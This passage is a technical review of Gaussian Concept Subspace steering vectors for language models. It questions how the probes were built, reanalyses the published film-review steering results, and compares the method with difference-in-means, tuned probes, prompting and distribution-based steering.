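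It is also doubtful that the grouping reflects the models' knowledge. The negative texts for both "bird" and "fish" are about other animals, so features common to all animals should largely cancel out of both probes. Knowing that birds and fish are both animals would then do little to make the vectors similar. The similarity probably has another cause, and there are two candidates in the way GPT-4o wrote the texts.

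The four animal vectors may be similar because their prompts share a template. The prompts differ only in the animal's name and include the same list of headings (physical features, habitat, behaviour, diet and locomotion), while the negative prompts have no such list. Each animal probe can therefore learn to recognise the same style of writing. Like the animal prompts, the place prompts call for compact descriptions, which may help explain why the place and animal vectors are close.

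The other is overlap between the negative texts. Suppose a model represents five animals along perpendicular directions of equal length, and the negative texts for four of them are all about the fifth. Each of the four difference-in-means vectors is then one animal's direction minus the fifth's, so any two of them have a cosine of 0.5, although the animals are unrelated in the model. Something similar may have happened with sports, the tightest group. The printed negative examples for cycling, football and tennis are all about marathons in difficulty. Three texts are a tiny sample, but anyone with the full pool could count how often marathons appear.

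### Checks that would tell more

Testing the vectors on a new pool of texts from another source would show whether they represent something broader than GPT-4o's phrasing. For "island", both the positive and negative texts could come from the same travel guides and local newspapers. High accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee that accuracy will hold up on other data. Ying and colleagues found that probes for truth scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only about 0.55 on lies a model told to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so it may help to build the pool from several sources as well as test on a new one.

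The same test should include a single probe trained on all the training texts, and a difference-in-means vector. All the methods should use the same training texts, and the test texts should be held out from the start. If the single-probe vector does as well as the GCS mean vector, the extra 999 probes have not improved classification.

The heatmaps need a control concept that should not belong to the group. GPT-4o could describe an arbitrary collection of household objects under the headings of the animal prompt, and the probe could learn to separate these texts from the negative texts for "bird". If the resulting vector is as close to "fish" as the "bird" vector is, the heatmap reflects how the texts were put together. A LessWrong post, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, used similar controls to re-examine two papers that found neat geometric relations between categories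 of words, including perpendicular directions for different levels of a hierarchy. The same relations appeared for nonsense categories filled with random objects, and for word vectors from an untrained model. The post's explanation is that vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular by default. This doesn't explain the high cosines in GCS, but the same kind of control would still apply.

None of these checks tests whether the spread of the vectors captures different facets of the concept. Appapogu and colleagues offer a way to test this. They draw samples from a concept's representation, steer the model with each one, and score both whether the text stays on the concept and how much of the concept's variety the samples cover. A representation of "animals" that only produces mammals would score poorly on coverage. For GCS, if the spread captures facets, steering with different sampled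 vectors for "island" should produce text about different kinds of island. If the spread is mostly noise, the samples should produce much the same text as the mean vector.

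## How to steer with the vectors, and what the published test shows

To steer a model with GCS, Zhao and colleagues blend a concept vector into its hidden states as it writes:

h_new = (1 − a)h + a·v

Here h is the hidden state of the last token at some layer, v is the concept vector for that layer, and a is the strength, a small number between 0 and 1. The procedure has four steps.

1. For every layer except the first and last, choose the vector to steer with.
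2. Each time the model processes a new token, rescale v to match the range of that token's hidden state.
3. Replace h with (1 − a)h + a·v and let the model carry on to the next layer.
4. Try several strengths, and keep the one that moves the text furthest towards the concept before it becomes repetitive or garbled.

Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the concept's direction v is (1, 0). Scaling v to the length of h gives (5, 0), and a strength of 0.1 then gives 0.9 × (3, 4) + 0.1 × (5, 0) = (3.2, 3.6). Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they match the length of h or the range of its values. The more common formula, h + αv, adds the vector without shrinking h.

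Small strengths have large effects because the shrinking repeats at every steered layer. Zhao and colleagues steer 30 layers of Llama-2-7B. At a strength of 0.064, each layer keeps 93.6 per cent of h, so only about 14 per cent of the original content remains after the last one. At 0.038 the figure is 31 per cent, and at 0.080 it is 8 per cent (calculated for this reference). The layers also add new content, which keeps the model's output from becoming completely incoherent.

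Blending moves h towards v, but v is a set of probe weights for scoring hidden states, and real hidden states may lie nowhere near it. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) makes the related objection that adding probe weights to hidden states can change other concepts too. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the concept shifts hidden states by (1, 0), text length shifts them along (1, 1), and the probe points along (1, −1). That vector equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it strengthens the concept but also moves the hidden state along the text-length direction.

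### The film-review test

Zhao and colleagues tried to turn angry film reviews into joyful ones. GPT-4o wrote the training texts, 30-word joyful and angry reviews. The prompts were identical apart from the tone, so these texts are better matched than the ones for islands or birds. But both prompts included an instruction to use emotion words such as "joyful" or "angry", so a probe could still rely on those words.

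Zhao and colleagues then asked the chat version of Llama-2-7B for an angry review of a named film in at most ten words, while steering the model towards joy. One unsteered review was "Awful, predictable, and cringeworthy." With the 1σ vector at strength 0.064, the model wrote "Creative writing, beautiful acting, fun movie." With the difference-in-means vector at strength 0.069, one review repeated the word "Good" endlessly. They had picked this review as one of the examples to show each method at its best.

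GPT-4o scored every review from 0 to 10 for joy and for how repetitive or chaotic it was. Zhao and colleagues call the second score "coherence", but "disorder" is clearer because lower scores are better. They tested nine steering strengths from 0.038 to 0.080. The averages over all nine were calculated for this reference.

| Vector | Best joy (strength) | Disorder at that strength | Joy at 0.064 | Average joy | Average disorder |
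|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCS, 1σ | 2.98 (0.064) | 4.86 | 2.98 | 1.76 | 4.82 |
| GCS, 2σ | 2.63 (0.059) | 5.85 | 2.46 | 1.92 | 5.32 |
| GCS, 3σ | 2.57 (0.064) | 5.63 | 2.57 | 1.88 | 4.92 |
| GCS, 4σ | 2.72 (0.074) | 6.80 | 2.22 | 1.81 | 4.85 |
| GCS, 5σ | 2.46 (0.059) | 4.77 | 1.68 | 1.69 | 4.81 |
| Single-probe | 3.02 (0.069) | 5.92 | 2.58 | 2.01 | 5.22 |
| Difference-in-means | 1.80 (0.069) | 5.44 | 1.24 | 1.33 | 5.07 |

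None of the methods works very well, as the best average joy score is only about 3 out of 10. The published results don't include scores for unsteered reviews, so we can't tell how much of the disorder comes from steering.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the single-probe vector can match the 1σ vector's effect but is less robust. The strongest argument for GCS is that, at their best strengths, the two vectors produce about the same joy while the 1σ vector produces less disorder. But the single-probe vector has the higher average joy. If robustness means working across a range of strengths, the single-probe vector is also more robust. Its joy score is at least 2 at six of the nine strengths, compared with four for the 1σ vector, whose score falls from 2.98 at strength 0.064 to 1.78 at 0.074.

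The paper suggests that the single-probe vector does well because it was trained on all the data and may therefore lie near the centre of the Gaussian. That is plausible, but it weakens the paper's claim about robustness, because if both vectors point in nearly the same direction, neither should be much more robust than the other.

### Averaging removes the spread

The test has a more basic problem. To keep the experiment simple, Zhao and colleagues steer with the average of the sampled vectors in each range, not with individual samples. Averaging cancels almost all the scatter. If they averaged 1,000 samples, as in their other experiments, the result would have a cosine above 0.999 with the mean vector, for any of the five ranges. Even with 100 samples the cosine would be above 0.99. (Both figures were calculated for this reference, assuming the usual average cosine of 0.85 between observed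 vectors.)

The five GCS rows are therefore nearly five runs of the same experiment, yet at a strength of 0.064 their joy scores range from 1.68 to 2.98. That gap of 1.30 is more than three times the gap between the 1σ and single-probe vectors at the same strength. The decimals in the published scores are consistent with averages over 48 to 50 reviews each, few enough for chance to affect the scores considerably.

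Treating the five GCS rows as repeats gives a rough measure of the noise. At a given strength, their joy scores have a standard deviation of about 0.28, so an average over nine strengths should vary by about 0.09 (calculated for this reference). The single-probe vector's average is 0.19 above the average of all five GCS rows, a gap about twice its standard error, which is suggestive at most. The difference-in-means vector's average is 0.49 below the GCS average, a gap nearly five times its standard error, so the probes probably did steer better than difference-in-means in this test. Another set of training reviews might still give a different result.

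The test compares an average of many probes with a single probe, so it doesn't show whether the distribution itself is useful. A proper test would steer with, say, 50 vectors sampled from the distribution and compare the results with 50 runs of the mean vector using different random seeds. If the sampled vectors produced no more variety than the mean vector, their spread would be of no use in steering.

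### A later test against one tuned probe

Other researchers have since tested GCS once. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared it with a single, carefully tuned probe on six models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and six sets of human-written texts. To train the probe, they rescaled every coordinate of the hidden states to the same spread, tried several penalty weights, kept the one whose probe best classified a separate validation set, and retrained.

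The tuned probe had higher accuracy than GCS in all 36 combinations of model and dataset when averaged over layers, and in 33 of 36 at the best layer. The gap at the best layer was modest, with the tuned probe at 86.6 per cent and GCS at 84.9. A probe with a fixed penalty, equivalent to scikit-learn's default, averaged 83.6 per cent, and difference-in-means averaged 82.7. GCS beat the simplest methods, but choosing the penalty well helped more than training many probes. Gao and colleagues ran GCS with its original settings, so building GCS from tuned probes might close the gap.

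The directions from GCS and difference-in-means were more stable than those from the tuned probe: they changed less, on average across layers, when Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a fifth of the training data. However, GCS took much longer to train.

They also steered with both kinds of vector, using 100 neutral prompts about films and three random seeds. A language model judged the texts without knowing which method had produced them. Among cases where both methods gave valid text, the tuned probe had a stronger effect on sentiment, and the texts were comparable in quality and naturalness. The comparison covered 300 cases, compared with about 50 reviews at each strength in the original test. The results do not support the claim that GCS steers better than one good probe.

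### Choosing a vector

Trying a prompt first makes sense. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. A language model scored the steered answers for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The combined score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it sharply. Prompting averaged 0.894, difference-in-means 0.239 and linear probes 0.098. Llama-2 would presumably write a joyful review if asked, so steering is mainly worth the effort where prompts are unreliable or users can get round them.

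Difference-in-means is the natural baseline among the simple vectors because it takes little compute and Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it for steering. In AxBench, it detected concepts about as well as a probe (0.942 against 0.940, where 1 is perfect), but its steering score was more than twice the probe's. So the high accuracy of GCS vectors is weak evidence that they steer well.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) offers the explanation that probes pick up directions that predict the concept but have little effect on the model's later computation. Restricting a probe to the 8 to 128 directions with the most downstream influence improved its steering substantially, often to about the level of difference-in-means. Averaging probes wouldn't have the same benefit, because it keeps any ineffective component they share.

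In the film-review test, by contrast, probes did better than difference-in-means. The amount of data may be one reason, since Wu and colleagues trained on only 144 examples per concept. But in the 2025 follow-up on sparse autoencoders, Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary difference-in-means steered Llama-3.1-8B better than an ordinary probe for four of six concepts and tied with it for one. Overall, the evidence favours trying difference-in-means first.

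The follow-up's filtering may improve either kind of vector. The modest gains described earlier came from keeping only the features that best separate positive from negative texts. Another version of the paper keeps all the features but multiplies the best ones by 10 to 100, and reports larger gains. The success rate is the increase in the share of answers that show the desired behaviour:

| Concept | Probe | Filtered probe | Difference-in-means | Filtered difference-in-means |
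|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10% | 22% | 18% | 24% |
| Corrigibility | 6% | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Short-term reward | 14% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 18% | 22% | 38% | 44% |
| Political speech | 12% | 22% | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 8% | −2% | 2% |

Eleven of the twelve gains are between 4 and 16 percentage points, and the other is 2. With 50 prompts per concept, each answer counts for 2 points, so many of these gains amount to two or three answers. Zhao and colleagues tried 35 combinations of filter settings on this model. If they chose the best one using the same 50 prompts, the gains are partly luck. Still, all twelve differences are positive, so the method is worth trying on models that have a trained autoencoder.

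Autoencoder features can also be used directly as steering vectors. They scored only 0.165 in AxBench. But in *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and name the features, which brought their score close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method.

### Methods that use a distribution

For varied outputs, sampling hidden states is a better option than GCS, which samples probe weights. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, from ICML 2026, samples hidden states from an affine subspace, which is a central point plus a few directions for moving away from it. Sampling different points steers the model towards different examples of the concept.

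Appapogu and colleagues centre their samples on the average hidden state of texts about the concept, then steer with the same blending formula as GCS. Blending makes more sense with this method because the samples lie near real hidden states. On Google's small Gemma-3-1B model, sampling from an affine subspace based on differences in means scored 1.59 out of 2 on a measure that includes variety, compared with 1.04 for a single difference-in-means vector. Sampling in random directions around the same centre scored 1.39, so most of the improvement came from the centre. On the three other models, random directions did much worse, which suggests that the choice of directions matters too. Prompting scored 0.98 on the small model but generally did best on the larger ones.

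In *Learning Distribution-Wise Control in Representation Space for Language Models*, Deng, Chang and Chen (2025) learn a distribution by training for the final task. They build on representation fine-tuning, which trains small networks to edit hidden states while the language model stays fixed. Their networks output a mean and a variance for each edit, then sample the edit from that distribution during training. On Llama-3-8B, doing this in the first quarter of the layers raised average accuracy from 86.6 to 89.1 per cent on eight common-sense benchmarks, and from 76.6 to 77.4 per cent on seven arithmetic ones. Doing it in every layer lowered the common-sense average to 85.1 per cent.

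Sampling doesn't always help once training is over. In a separate comparison, Deng and colleagues got 89.3 per cent on common sense and 79.2 on arithmetic using only the learned mean, against 86.9 and 76.8 with full sampling. On open-ended instructions, sampling did better, scoring 83.7 against 80.1 for the mean. For reasoning, the randomness seems to be useful mainly during training. GCS has no equivalent stage, because its fitting procedure doesn't include checking whether the spread improves the output.

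### Choosing the strength

Steering strength can matter as much as the choice of vector. Too little barely changes the text, and too much makes it incoherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the current way of choosing a strength as ad hoc tuning. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) draws candidate strengths from a Gaussian and measures how each affects the model's output.

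Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, set the steering strength separately for every token and layer. They collect hidden states from prompts that show the target behaviour, compress them with PCA, and measure how far a steered state is from the centre of the collected states, allowing for the spread of those states in each direction. They then use the largest strength that keeps the steered state within the distance that covers 95 per cent of the collected states.

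On open-ended text, this method had the highest average success on all six models tested. On Llama-3.1-8B it corrected 64 per cent of the answers that lacked the target behaviour, against 33 and 36 per cent for two fixed strengths. Its text was slightly less predictable to a language model (perplexity 4.6, against 4.1 and 4.5), which roughly indicates lower fluency. However, Vogels and colleagues didn't tune the fixed strengths for each task, so a well-chosen fixed strength may close some of the gap. Adapting the strength also doesn't guarantee fluent text. MERA, another adaptive method, reached a perplexity of 27.5 when steering the same model's refusals.

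Several of these methods use distributions, but of quite different things:

| Method | What has a distribution | How the method uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GCS (Zhao and colleagues) | Weights of probes trained on different subsets | Steers with the average of the samples |
| Appapogu and colleagues | Points around the concept's average hidden state | Steers with individual samples |
| Deng and colleagues | Edits learned for a task | Samples during training, and sometimes afterwards |
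| Vogels and colleagues | Hidden states that show the target behaviour | Limits the strength |
| *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* | Steering strengths | Searches for a good strength |

Only GCS models the weights of probes, so its spread describes uncertainty about a classifier, not the variety of texts about a concept.

### When one direction isn't enough

Some behaviours are hard to steer with any fixed vector, however well estimated. Braun found that steering effects on Llama-2-7B-chat varied between prompts and were unreliable for many of the 36 behaviours tested. Braun argues that a single direction is too simple an approximation of how the model represents those behaviours. *WAQS* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, by treating the hidden states of positive and negative texts as two Gaussians. The best vector then depends on the model's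 hidden state, unless the two Gaussians have the same covariance, in which case one vector suits every hidden state. If that shared covariance is also equal in all directions, the vector is the difference in means.

Braun also offers a check to run before steering. For each pair of examples that differ only in the behaviour, you subtract the negative example's hidden state from the positive one's, then compute the cosine between that difference and the average difference across pairs. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where these cosines were high. If they are low, more data or more probes will mostly give a better estimate of a direction that doesn't work well, so it is probably better to divide the behaviour into narrower ones or use a method that adapts to each prompt.
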